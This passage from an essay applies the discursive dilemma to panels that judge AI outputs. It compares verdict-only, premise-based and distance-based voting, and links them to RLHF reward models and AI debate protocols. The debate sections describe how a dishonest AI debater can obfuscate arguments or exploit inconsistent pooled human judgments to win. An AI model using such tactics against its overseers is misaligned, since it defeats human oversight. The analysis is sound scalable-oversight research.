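| Choose a consistent set that keeps as many majority judgments as possible | Systematicity and independence | A three-way tie, with one set for "ready" and two for "not ready" |
| Accept P, Q or C only if everyone does, and otherwise accept its negation | Systematicity, but not independence | Not-P, not-Q, not ready |
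| Vote on the verdict alone | Completeness and systematicity | Not ready, with no judgment on P or Q |
| Accept a claim or its negation only with a supermajority | Completeness | No judgment on any claim |
| Report every majority judgment | Consistency | P, Q, not ready |

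## The case for voting only on the overall verdict

Under verdict-only voting, Ana, Ben and Cleo decide by two to one that the patch is not ready, and the panel takes no position on whether it fixes the bug or breaks anything else. This leaves the panel's judgments incomplete, but a defender of the method can answer that nobody needs the missing ones. The developer has to decide whether to merge the patch, and that depends only on whether it is ready. The evaluators already considered both other questions in reaching their own verdicts.

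Premise-based voting would lead the panel to merge the patch although only Ana thinks it is ready. With more premises, it can produce a result that everyone rejects, as in the pay rise example, where the employees' votes on three premises commit them to a sacrifice they all reject. Pettit (2003) gives this example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* and accepts the risk so that the group can reason consistently. Kornhauser and Sager reply that acting on the view of one third of a community against the other two thirds may sometimes be acceptable but is a poor general rule for a democracy. Their point about fairness matters less on a panel that exists to be accurate, but a developer still needs a good reason to merge a patch that two of three reviewers say isn't ready.

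### Agreement without shared reasons

Ben and Cleo agree that the patch isn't ready but disagree about why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that similar agreements are common in law. People in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave the fundamental principles open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect. Ben and Cleo agree on even less, since they don't share a narrow explanation either. But the practical advantage is the same, because a panel that had to agree on its reasons first could lose a verdict that most of its members already support.

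Pettit, citing Sunstein, concedes that premise-based voting may not be possible when the members of a group vote for different reasons that overlap only in part, because they then have no common list of premises to vote on.

Kornhauser and Sager go further and question whether premises deserve priority even when a group has such a list. They imagine a vote on easing a restrictive abortion law. One third of the group opposes the change, one third supports it on grounds of gender equality, and one third on grounds of personal autonomy. The proposal wins by two to one, even though each ground loses by the same margin. The supporters may be surer that the existing law is unjust than of either principle. According to Kornhauser and Sager, moral reasoning runs in both directions between principles and conclusions, so a person can keep a firm conclusion and revise the principle meant to support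 it.

Kornhauser and Sager also see no general reason to trust people's small factual judgments more than their large ones. An experienced reviewer may expect trouble from a patch without being able to say whether it will fail to fix the bug or break something else. Her doubt is about the overall verdict, C, and she has nowhere to record it on a form with questions only about P and Q.

Small doubts about the premises can also add up. Suppose Ana thinks P and Q are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of being true. She votes yes on each premise, but the chance that both are true is only 49 percent, so she should vote no on C. The panel then rejects the patch three to zero, even though both premises pass two to one. Kornhauser and Sager make this argument with an example about car emissions, but they note that civil trials seem to work differently, in that someone convinced of each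 element must accept the whole claim. They also give an example in which premise-based voting is the better choice given the evaluators' levels of confidence, and conclude that neither method should always be preferred.

Voting only on the verdict also avoids the difficulty of deciding what counts as a premise. Legal doctrine identifies the issues in a court, but elsewhere most reasons rest on further reasons, and someone has to choose where to stop. A developer could divide "breaks nothing else" into separate claims about speed, security and compatibility, and each division would create another way for the majorities to conflict.

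Voting only on the overall verdict also requires less work from evaluators. Three people who each judge P, Q and C give nine answers, and a developer could instead use those nine answers to collect verdicts from nine people. The saving in time is smaller, because a careful evaluator still has to think about P and Q before answering. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. A single verdict is natural to give and usable in training, but carries little information.

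### Ballots, juries and training labels

Verdict-only voting is already common. Carr, in *Deliberation verses outcome*, gives the secret ballot and the American criminal jury as examples. Election officials count votes without asking how each voter reached a decision. A court may ask each juror to confirm the verdict, but the judge can't make jurors explain it. Juries usually need unanimity rather than a majority, but they too combine only final judgments. Carr thinks privacy helps voters follow their consciences and lets jurors argue freely. Carr also says that verdict-only voting gives members no reason to vote insincerely.

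Developers use the same approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In the basic form that Conitzer and colleagues describe, evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The instructions may mention several qualities, such as helpfulness and lack of bias, but the evaluator makes one overall choice. A judge who names the winner of an AI debate also gives a single verdict.

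Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that when evaluators disagree about which of two responses is better, developers in many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. A vote of two to one then produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

This changes the voting rule that the training applies. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives the probability that an evaluator prefers response *y* to response *z* as σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). Here *r* is the score and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), so the probability rises with *y*'s lead in score. Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. The best fit then makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher score means a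 higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the responses by the share of comparisons they win, which is the *Borda rule*.

If the developer first reduces the votes to majority labels, each response wins or loses outright against each rival. The scores then rank responses by how many of these contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. To see the difference, suppose three evaluators rank responses *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and two others rank them *y*, *z*, *x*.

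| Response | Votes against each rival | Average share of votes (Borda) | Majorities won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 of 5 against *y*, 3 of 5 against *z* | 60% | 2 |
| *y* | 2 of 5 against *x*, 5 of 5 against *z* | 70% | 1 |
| *z* | 2 of 5 against *x*, 0 of 5 against *y* | 20% | 0 |

A reward model fitted to all the votes puts *y* first, because everyone ranks it first or second. A model fitted to majority labels puts *x* first, although two of the five evaluators rank it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, which its critics see as a preference for bland ones.

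For a yes-or-no verdict, both rules select the option with more votes, and a single majority vote on C cannot contradict itself. A ranking of three or more responses combines several linked verdicts, which can conflict. When Ana, Ben and Cleo ranked three AI outputs by overall quality, the majorities formed a cycle in which each output lost to another. Avoiding votes on premises didn't prevent this contradiction.

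A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each response one number. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences to find the mix of responses that does best against its strongest rival. In the evaluators' cycle, that mix contains each output a third of the time if training does not keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Such a mix may suit a question with several good answers, but it is less suited to a patch, which a developer must either merge or leave out.

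Comparing two outputs also doesn't give a verdict on either one. If two AI systems each submit a patch, the evaluators can agree on which is better while thinking that neither is ready.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

Carr objects to verdict-only voting mainly because the group cannot justify its decision. He imagines a college committee that denies a student, Sarah, a graduation prize even though, on each of the three criteria, a majority finds that she qualifies. When she asks why, the college can reply only that the committee has decided and that its discussions are private.

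The same problem arises in training. If the panel labels a patch "not ready", an AI system cannot learn from that label alone whether it should have fixed the bug properly or taken more care with the rest of the code. It can learn this only from patterns across many labelled patches, and some information cannot be recovered even from a large number of labels. Halpern and colleagues report that if each evaluator makes just one comparison, an even split may mean that nobody has a strong preference or that two groups strongly disagree. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per evaluator are enough to tell these cases apart.

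But votes on the premises wouldn't give the system a useful reason in the patch case either, because the panel accepts both P and Q and so finds no fault to correct. The useful information is in Ben's and Cleo's individual reasons, which the developer can collect as written comments without a vote. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues thought open comments were natural and informative but hard to use with the training methods of the time. They suggested that a language model could convert the comments into structured preferences. Carr's objection is therefore strongest against a developer who discards the evaluators' reasons, and weaker against one who keeps them but counts only the verdicts.

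### Three decisions in a row

The panel's record stays free of contradiction only if nobody later asks it a related question. Suppose the developer asks Ana, Ben and Cleo one question a week. In the first week, a support team wants to close the bug report, so the panel votes on whether the patch fixes the bug and says yes by two to one. In the second, a testing team wants to know whether it can skip some checks, so the panel votes on whether the patch breaks anything else and says by two to one that it doesn't. In the third, the panel votes on whether the patch is ready to merge and says no by two to one. The panel has voted on one question at a time, yet its record now contains P, Q and not-C.

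Pettit argues that any group with a shared purpose will sooner or later face this problem. The group has to make judgments about what to do and how to do it. These build up until they settle the answer to some new question, and a majority may reject that answer. This can happen even if members supported the earlier judgments for different reasons, so incompletely theorised agreement doesn't protect the group.

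The group can then accept what follows from its earlier judgments, reverse one of them, or leave the contradiction unresolved. Pettit thinks contradictions make a group ineffective, because actions based on conflicting judgments can't all serve the same purpose. He thinks they also make members and outsiders lose respect for the group. A group may sometimes reverse an earlier judgment, but nobody could take it seriously if it always did so. He concludes that such groups must usually decide new questions by following their past judgments.

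If the panel follows this advice, it has to approve the patch in the third week, although only Ana thinks it is ready. In effect, this is premise-based voting spread over three weeks. The result also depends on the order of the questions. If the panel had voted on C first and P second, it would have had to conclude in the third week that the patch breaks something else.

Kornhauser and Sager point out that voting on reasons doesn't guarantee consistency over time either. They describe three laws whose justification depends on two claims, A and B. The first law is justified if A is true and B is false, the second if both are false, and the third if both are true. A legislature that votes on the reasons each time and passes all three laws must have accepted A for the first and third but rejected it for the second. To avoid this, it would also need a rule that makes earlier votes on reasons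 binding.

A defender of verdict-only voting can also reply that Pettit's argument doesn't apply to a panel of raters. Courts and political parties need to present themselves as consistent because people rely on their reasoning. Raters may never meet, and different people may do the work each week. Pettit distinguishes groups that reason together from mere "aggregates" of individuals. A developer can treat the raters' votes as measurements, and a conflict between two measurements is only a reason to check the patch again.

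This answers Pettit's point about respect but not his point about effectiveness. The developer in the example closes the bug report, skips the checks and keeps the patch out of the code. At least one of these decisions rests on a false judgment, and together they leave the developer with a bug marked as fixed and a fix that isn't used. If the developer instead trains one reward model on all three labels, the training data will contain a patch that meets both conditions for readiness but is labeled "not ready". The model could learn from this that readiness requires something more.

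The reply also fails when the panel has to explain its decision, as in a safety audit, or when later panels must treat its verdicts as precedents. A developer can avoid these difficulties by asking only about C, as long as no other decision depends on P or Q. But the support team still needs a judgment on P to decide whether to close the bug report, and the verdict that the patch isn't ready doesn't provide one.

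## The case for voting on the premises and deriving the verdict

Premise-based voting gives the support team the judgment it needs, because the panel has to decide whether the patch fixes the bug before reaching a verdict.

Before the vote, the developer writes down the premises and the rule that connects them to the verdict. The panel accepts P and Q, each by two to one, so it concludes that the patch is ready, and the developer merges it. The answers on C don't count, so the developer doesn't need to ask for them, though Ben and Cleo would both say no.

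The panel's judgments are {P, Q, C}, a complete and consistent set. On an odd-numbered panel, the method produces such a set from every profile, because P and Q are logically independent. Any two majority decisions on them are therefore consistent, and together they determine C. The method may not produce a consistent set when the premises constrain each other. If the premises were the three pairwise comparisons in a ranking of three AI outputs, for example, the majorities could form a cycle, and the panel would have no consistent premises from which to derive a verdict.

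### A group that owes reasons

Pettit defends premise-based voting with an argument from republican political theory, which holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere in their lives arbitrarily. A state has to tax and punish, so it needs safeguards that keep its power from being arbitrary. One safeguard is that people can contest its decisions. To do so, they must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, argue that those reasons are false or don't support the decision, and expect a fair hearing that could change the result. Pettit applies the same argument to workplaces, community organisations and families.

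People can contest a decision only if whoever made it stands by the reasons given. Pettit calls a person or group *conversable* if others can take its words at face value and use them to criticise what it does later. He argues that a group that votes only on verdicts can't be conversable, and writes that "there is no talking to a group that operates like this." Suppose the patch's author asks why the panel turned her work down. A majority says the bug is gone, and a majority says the patch breaks nothing else. Those majorities have ruled out every possible ground for the rejection, yet it stands.

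Under premise-based voting, a panel that rejects a patch must also reject at least one premise. The patch's author then knows which premise the panel rejected and can respond with a test or a correction.

Pettit compares the group to a man deciding whether to buy a Volvo. His economical side wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological side doesn't want a car but thinks a Volvo is the best one to have, and his status-conscious side wants both a car and a Volvo. If the three sides vote only on the purchase, he won't buy the Volvo, but if asked, he will say that he should get a car and that a Volvo is the best choice. Other people would see him as a collection of voices rather than a person with a view.

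Ben and Cleo could instead explain themselves separately, as judges do when they write their own opinions. Pettit considers this and still prefers to hold the group to account, because it outlasts its members and often has too many of them to question one by one. His other argument would apply even to a small, permanent group. When a group votes on the verdict, the result depends on which premises have majority support and on how far those majorities overlap, but only the premises are reasons that someone could challenge. The patch's author can dispute that her code breaks a feature, but not that P and Q have mostly different supporters.

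The point about numbers is weak for a panel of three, since the author can read and answer both Ben's and Cleo's comments. It is stronger when hundreds of raters each judge a few outputs and then leave, because only the pooled record remains. The argument about overlap shows that overlap isn't a reason one can debate, but overlap could still be useful as evidence, which matters to a developer who wants accuracy more than a good argument.

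Pettit doesn't expect every group to vote on premises, and he accepts that a large electorate may be unable to. His clearest case is a committee, such as one awarding a prize or contract, that an outside authority has told to decide only on stated considerations. A panel with a written evaluation guideline is similar. If the guideline defines "ready" as P and Q, a reviewer who distrusts the patch for a reason she can't name is no longer answering the question the developer asked. If the developer still wants to hear her doubt, the guideline needs changing.

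Voting on premises may also make evaluators more careful. Pettit suggests that people who vote only on the verdict can hide a prejudice more easily and may stop thinking once one premise has settled their vote. Once Ben finds a broken feature, he knows his verdict is no and has little reason to check the bug fix. If he has to vote on P and Q separately, he must check both. This prediction is plausible, but Pettit offers no experiment to support it.

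### Rubrics and atomic claims

Developers already judge many AI outputs piece by piece. A *rubric* lists criteria and assigns points to each, and an evaluator decides which criteria an output meets. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how models handle medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. A model's score on a conversation is the share of available points it earns. In the standard scoring, a language model rather than a panel of people decides whether each criterion is met. A developer who gives a rubric to several human evaluators has to choose how to combine their answers.

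Developers can check a long factual answer in a similar way. They split it into *atomic claims*, each stating a single fact, and an evaluator checks the claims one at a time. A short biography might claim that its subject was born in Lyon and that she trained as a chemist. The statement that the biography contains no errors is then a compound claim with one premise for each atomic claim.

Adding up points can avoid the dilemma if the developer doesn't round too early. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth one point each, and three evaluators each think the output misses a different one. Each evaluator gives it two points, so the average total is two. If the developer instead averages the answers on each criterion first, each criterion gets two thirds of a point and the total is still two. The order makes no difference because both steps are only addition.

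The two methods give different results once the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion. Every criterion passes by two to one, so the output scores three points, a total that no evaluator gave it. If the pass mark is three, the output passes although every evaluator would have failed it. To avoid this, the developer can keep the average answer on each criterion and apply the pass mark only to the total. That works for a score, but a panel that has to state whether the output meets each criterion must still round its answers to yes or no.

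### Debates that divide a claim

In a *recursive* debate, one AI system divides its claim into sub-claims and the other chooses one to dispute. The first system then divides that sub-claim, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for some input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the program uses a different version of the library. A judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

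The original theory of debate put no limit on the computing power that an honest system might need to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this weakness for tasks whose solution a person could in principle check in full. It represents the task as a program *M* that runs for *T* steps and sometimes requires a human judgment. These judgments come from an *oracle*, the computer science term for a black box that returns an answer to any query in one step.

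In the simplest protocol, system A writes out the full run of *M*, including the answers it predicts people would give. System B then names one step as wrong. A verifier, which applies the rules of the debate, checks only that step, using at most one human judgment. If A has made a mistake, an honest B can find it by running *M* itself. An honest system on either side needs computing time proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than *M* takes, however much its opponent uses. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*, so if an AI system drafted a long contract, for instance, a person would need to read only a few sentences of it.

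This efficiency requires A to write out an argument detailed enough for a person to check all of it, even though nobody will. That may be impractical for a very long task. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed parts, but it is vulnerable to the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest system can divide an easy question into sub-claims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one.

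Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. A dishonest system can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. Both systems can infer that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can identify which one.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol in the 2025 article, the prover, Alice, divides a claim into sub-claims, and the second system, an estimator called Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice disputes one estimate as too high or too low. The debate moves to that sub-claim, and the process repeats until the last round, where a human judgment tests Bob's estimate. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is larger. Bob no longer has to find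 the false range. If one of *q* ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, he can give each range a probability of 1/*q*, and Alice can't show that any of these estimates is far wrong.

The same freedom lets Bob attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is (*ε*, *ρ*)-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by less than *ε* always changes the probability of the main claim by less than *ρε*. Their main theorem sets *ρ* at one half. An honest prover needs stability to be sure of winning, but an honest estimator can withstand a dishonest prover without it, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

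The argument that a patch is ready because P and Q are true isn't stable. Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and both premises are true. If Bob lowers the probability of each from 1 to just above 0.95, the probability that both are true falls by almost 0.10, but the condition requires the fall to be less than 0.025.

Alice can repair the argument by gathering several pieces of evidence for each premise and accepting the premise if most of them support it. This is still a majority vote on each premise, but it counts pieces of evidence instead of people. Suppose three separate tests support P and three others support Q. Even if Bob lowers the probability of each test result to 0.95, P and Q each keep a probability of about 0.993. The probability that both are true is then about 0.986, and the fall of 0.014 is within the limit.

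The repair is safe only if the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require each piece to give the right answer with high probability, regardless of the answers on the other pieces. If all three tests for P run in the same faulty setup, they can agree on a false result, and the majority will confirm it. The debate doesn't reveal whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that another way, including by checking whether people's doubts about the different pieces have a common source. If the same evaluators interpret all three tests and share a misunderstanding, asking about three tests instead of one gives little protection.

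### When the oracle is a panel

These protocols rely on human judgment but don't specify how to obtain it from people who disagree. Irving's UK AISI post on systematic human error models the human judge as a function *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, *H*(P) would give yes a probability of two thirds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe such a distribution as the result of picking a person at random and asking for their judgment.

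They give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. System A excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If system B disputes this, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The result depends on the size of the raters' margin rather than on a majority vote.

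The guarantee for this protocol depends on how sensitive the program *M* is to small errors in these shares. If the oracle's probabilities change by at most *δ*, the probability that *M* answers yes must change by less than *Kδ* for some constant *K*. A program that averages many people's answers meets this condition with a small *K*, but a program that checks whether an odd number of people said yes doesn't, because changing a single answer reverses its result. The number of human answers needed depends on *K* and not on the length of the task, but it can still be enormous. With *K* equal to 1, the constants in the published proof, which aren't meant as advice on panel size, require almost 20 million answers to settle one disputed step.

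For the patch, *M* can be a short program that takes an answer about P and an answer about Q and outputs "ready" if both are yes. Its result depends on how Ana, Ben and Cleo supply the answers.

| Who answers | Chance that the program outputs "ready" |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, picked at random, answers both questions | 1/3 |
| A new evaluator, picked at random, answers each question | 4/9 |
| The majority of the panel answers each question | 1 |

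When one person answers both questions, only Ana produces "ready", so the chance of "ready" equals the share of votes for C. When the program picks a new person for each question, as in the 2024 article, it sometimes combines Ben's yes on P with Cleo's yes on Q, and the chance rises to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Under the article's definition, a program decides a question only if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the true answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. Because 4/9 lies between these thresholds, the theorem gives no guarantee for this patch.

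Taking the panel's majority removes the randomness and lets the developer use the simplest protocol. It also turns the debate into a premise-based vote. The system that argues against merging has to name a false step. If it disputes P or Q, the panel upholds that premise by two to one. It can't dispute the final step, because "ready" follows from P and Q. So it loses, although two of the three judges agree that the patch isn't ready.

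This result follows from combining the debate models with the discursive dilemma, and it doesn't contradict the theorem about the protocol. The theorem guarantees that honest debate reveals what *M* outputs when it uses the oracle's answers. But the pooled oracle answers yes to P, yes to Q and no to C, which is inconsistent even though each of the three people behind it is consistent. Whether the patch passes therefore depends on where the debate stops. It fails if the judges vote on the original claim, but passes if the systems first divide the claim into P and Q, even when the judges have learned nothing new.

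The UK AISI post suggests a way to protect debates against human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from a distribution *μ*. A contradiction in the pooled oracle is an example, since at least one of the three answers must be false and the votes don't show which. If *μ* gives P, Q and C equal weight, *ε* must be at least one third.

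Under the protocol in the post, Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may overwrite the oracle's answers on up to a share *ε* of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. In the patch debate, Bob could win by overwriting the answer on Q, even if the patch really were ready, so Alice would again need more than one line of support for each premise. Choosing *μ* is also difficult because people may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to very different ones.

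### A verdict that every judge rejects

The most serious objection to premise-based voting comes from cases like the pay rise example, in which everyone rejects the derived verdict. Suppose the developer adds a third condition for merging, that the patch is adequately documented (claim R).

| | P: fixes the reported bug | Q: breaks nothing else | R: has adequate documentation | C: ready to merge |
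|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

Every premise passes, so the panel concludes that the patch is ready. The developer merges it on the panel's advice, even though all three members would have refused to merge it.

The problem arises easily with long answers. Suppose three evaluators check a biography with thirty atomic claims, and each finds a mistake in a different one. The majority accepts all thirty claims, so the panel reports that the biography contains no errors, although every evaluator thinks it contains one. Whoever divides an output into claims can also affect how often this happens.

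Pettit accepts such results because he thinks only a group with consistent judgments can be an agent in its own right. In the pay rise example, the chairperson can announce that the group intends to give up the money when no employee intends to. The employees form their own intentions afterwards, to carry out the group's decision. Pettit doesn't think this makes the group mysterious, because its judgments still depend entirely on what its members think and which procedure they accept. He thinks a group can be rational only if it accepts that its view may differ from its members' views.

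That drawback may be worth accepting for a company or a political party, which has to act on its commitments for years. It is harder to justify for a panel of evaluators. The developer consults Ana, Ben and Cleo to find out about the patch, and doesn't need the panel to become an agent with a mind of its own.

Pettit gives a more flexible answer when discussing a case much like Kornhauser and Sager's appeal over a coerced confession. Two of three judges favour a new trial, but on different grounds, so premise-based voting denies it. Pettit agrees that this result is implausible but argues that a group can avoid it and still reason collectively. The group could decide that the majority for a new trial is more convincing than the votes on the grounds, and revise one of those votes. It could treat "at least one ground holds" as the only question. Or it could dismiss a ground only if every judge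 rejects it, because wrongly denying a new trial is the error it most wants to avoid.

The first of these remedies lets the verdict overrule a premise, and the second is verdict-only voting in a different form. If dismissing a ground requires unanimity, the premises still determine the verdict, and only the number of votes they need changes. For the patch, this amounts to the unanimity rule, so the panel would reject P, Q and R and conclude that the patch isn't ready, as all three members believe.

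A developer can choose a less strict threshold and still rule out the worst case. With three premises, the earlier formula for the smallest share that accepts every premise implies that each premise needs more than two thirds of the votes to guarantee that at least one voter supports the verdict, and more than five sixths to guarantee that a majority does.

Higher thresholds make the panel more likely to reject good patches. Suppose eight of ten evaluators accept all three premises and the other two reject all three. Each premise has 80 percent support, which is below a five-sixths threshold, so the panel rejects a patch that eight of its ten members consider ready. A developer might accept this for hospital software, where a bad patch could do far more damage than a delay, but probably not for a website's colour scheme.

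A panel can also keep the vote shares instead of rounding them to majorities. If the program picks a new evaluator at random for each of the three premises, it outputs "ready" with probability 8/27, or about 30 percent, which is below the one-third threshold for a no in the 2024 model of debate. The unanimous rejection then stays a no, but the panel can't give the patch's author a yes-or-no judgment on each premise.

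Another reply is that the evaluators should talk before they vote. Moen's *Collectivizing Public Reason* considers political groups that owe the public a reason for their decisions but may fail to give one when their members' judgments conflict. He defends a deliberative procedure, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. Ana may have noticed a gap in the documentation that Ben and Cleo missed, and they may each have run a test that she didn't. If they share what they found, they might learn that all three objections are sound, or that none is. But raters who work alone can't do this, and a panel that still disagrees after talking needs a voting rule.

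If the raters never meet, the developer can also ask each of them for a verdict and use it only as a warning. The premise votes still decide ordinary cases. When most raters reject the verdict that follows from those votes, the developer holds the patch back and has someone check the premises again. This adds one question to each form and would have stopped the merge that Ana, Ben and Cleo all opposed.

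## The case for the consistent answer closest to the votes

A developer who treats the verdict votes as a warning still needs a way to settle the panel's judgment when those votes conflict with the votes on the premises. The panel can count its members' answers on both the premises and the verdict, then adopt the consistent set of judgments that departs least from those answers.

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, proposed a rule of this kind after arguing that neither of the two familiar methods is satisfactory. She reasoned that a panel can contradict itself only if its possible answers include contradictory sets. Once the panel removes {P, Q, not-C} from the list, it only has to choose the remaining set that best fits the votes.

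### Counting disagreements

Three digits can represent a set of judgments on the patch, with 1 for yes and 0 for no on P, Q and C in that order. Only 111, 100, 010 and 000 are consistent. Ana submitted 111, Ben 100 and Cleo 010.

The *distance* between two sets is the number of claims on which they differ, which computer scientists call the *Hamming distance*. Ana's and Ben's forms differ on Q and C, so they are 2 apart. To find the panel's answer, the developer takes each consistent set in turn, adds up its distances from all the evaluators' forms, and picks the set with the smallest total. If *J* is the collection of complete and consistent sets, and *d* is the distance, the *distance-based rule* is:

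*F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = the set *A* in *J* that minimises *d*(*A*, *A*₁) + … + *d*(*A*, *A*ₙ)

The set 100, for example, differs from Ana's form on two claims, from Ben's on none and from Cleo's on two, for a total of 4. The table also covers two larger panels. On the panel of seven, three people submit 111, two submit 100 and two submit 010. On the panel of nine, two submit 111, four submit 100 and three submit 010.

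| Possible panel judgment | Ana, Ben and Cleo | Seven evaluators | Nine evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111: ready | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 100: fixes the bug, breaks something | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 010: breaks nothing, leaves the bug | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 000: fails on both counts | 5 | 13 | 13 |

Simple majorities contradict each other on all three panels. On the panel of seven, five evaluators accept P and five accept Q, but four reject C. The closest consistent answer is to accept the patch. On the panel of nine, six accept P and five accept Q, but seven reject C. The closest consistent answer there is that the patch breaks something else and should be rejected. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, three consistent answers tie for closest.

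Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, rewrite the total using only the number of people who accept each claim. Siding with the majority on every claim would produce the fewest disagreements, and overturning a majority adds its margin to the total. On the panel of seven, the margins are 3 for P, 3 for Q and 1 against C, so overturning the vote on C adds the least. On the panel of nine, the margins are 3 on P, 1 on Q and 5 on C, so overturning the vote on Q adds the least. If the majorities are consistent, the rule adopts them.

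The best argument for the rule is that, on this agenda, it overrides the panel's narrowest majority. Premise-based voting would merge the patch on both larger panels, even though only two evaluators on the panel of nine think it is ready. Verdict-only voting would reject it on both, even though the panel of seven rejects C by a single vote and accepts each premise by five to two. A developer with no reason to trust evaluators more on the premises than on the verdict, or the reverse, can decide by the size of the majorities.

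The rule also avoids the worst result of premise-based voting, which is overturning a unanimous verdict. In the earlier example with documentation as a third condition, the verdict has a margin of 3 votes and each premise has a margin of 1, so the rule overturns a premise. The panel concludes that the patch isn't ready, though it can't tell which condition fails. The same holds for every verdict that joins its premises with "and". If everyone rejects the verdict, everyone has also rejected some premise, so at least one premise lacks unanimous support, and giving it up departs less from the votes than overturning the verdict would.

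### From rankings and databases to judgments

The idea began with rankings in 1959, when the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the group ranking that differs least from the voters' rankings. He counted one difference each time the group ranking and a voter's ranking put a pair of options in opposite orders.

Computer scientists later used distances in *belief merging*, which combines conflicting sources of information into one consistent record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions a hospital combining patient data from several units. The merged record must satisfy certain *integrity constraints*, whatever the sources contain. A program measures how far each permitted record is from each source, combines those distances into a total for each record, and selects the record with the smallest total. In the patch case, the evaluators'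 forms are the sources, and the definition of "ready" is the constraint.

Pigozzi's version assumed that the evaluators all accept or all reject each compound formula, such as that definition. Miller and Osherson (2009), in *Methods for Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation*, defined the version in the table, which works directly on the claims in the agenda. They compared four ways of using distances and found that only one, which was new, has three attractive properties under every reasonable measure of distance.

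*The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with more complicated logical links. Eleven technicians examine a broken system. They know that component 1 is faulty, component 3 is faulty, or components 2 and 4 are both faulty. Three technicians blame only component 1, one blames 3 and 4, three blame only 3, and four blame 2 and 4. A majority clears each component, which would mean nothing is wrong with the system.

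The majorities that clear components 1 to 4 have margins of 5, 3, 3 and 1. Blaming component 1 would override a margin of 5, blaming component 3 a margin of 3, and blaming components 2 and 4 together a combined margin of 4. The distance-based rule therefore selects component 3 as the faulty one, although the most common diagnosis is that 2 and 4 are faulty.

### Largest majorities first, or a fixed order

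A panel can also use the size of its majorities without adding up distances. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters ranking three options, here *x*, *y* and *z*. Twelve voters prefer *x* to *y*, thirteen prefer *y* to *z*, and fifteen prefer *z* to *x*, so the majorities form a cycle. The *ranked pairs* method drops the narrowest majority, *x* over *y*, which leaves the ranking *y*, *z*, *x*. On the same votes, the Borda rule puts *z* first, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts *x* first.

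The corresponding method for judgments is the *ranked-agenda rule*. The panel adopts the judgment with the largest majority, then the next largest, and skips any that would contradict those it has already adopted. The panel of nine first adopts not-C, with seven votes, and then P, with six. Q would contradict those two judgments, so the panel rejects it. The panel of seven adopts P and Q first and must then accept C. The distance-based rule gives the same results.

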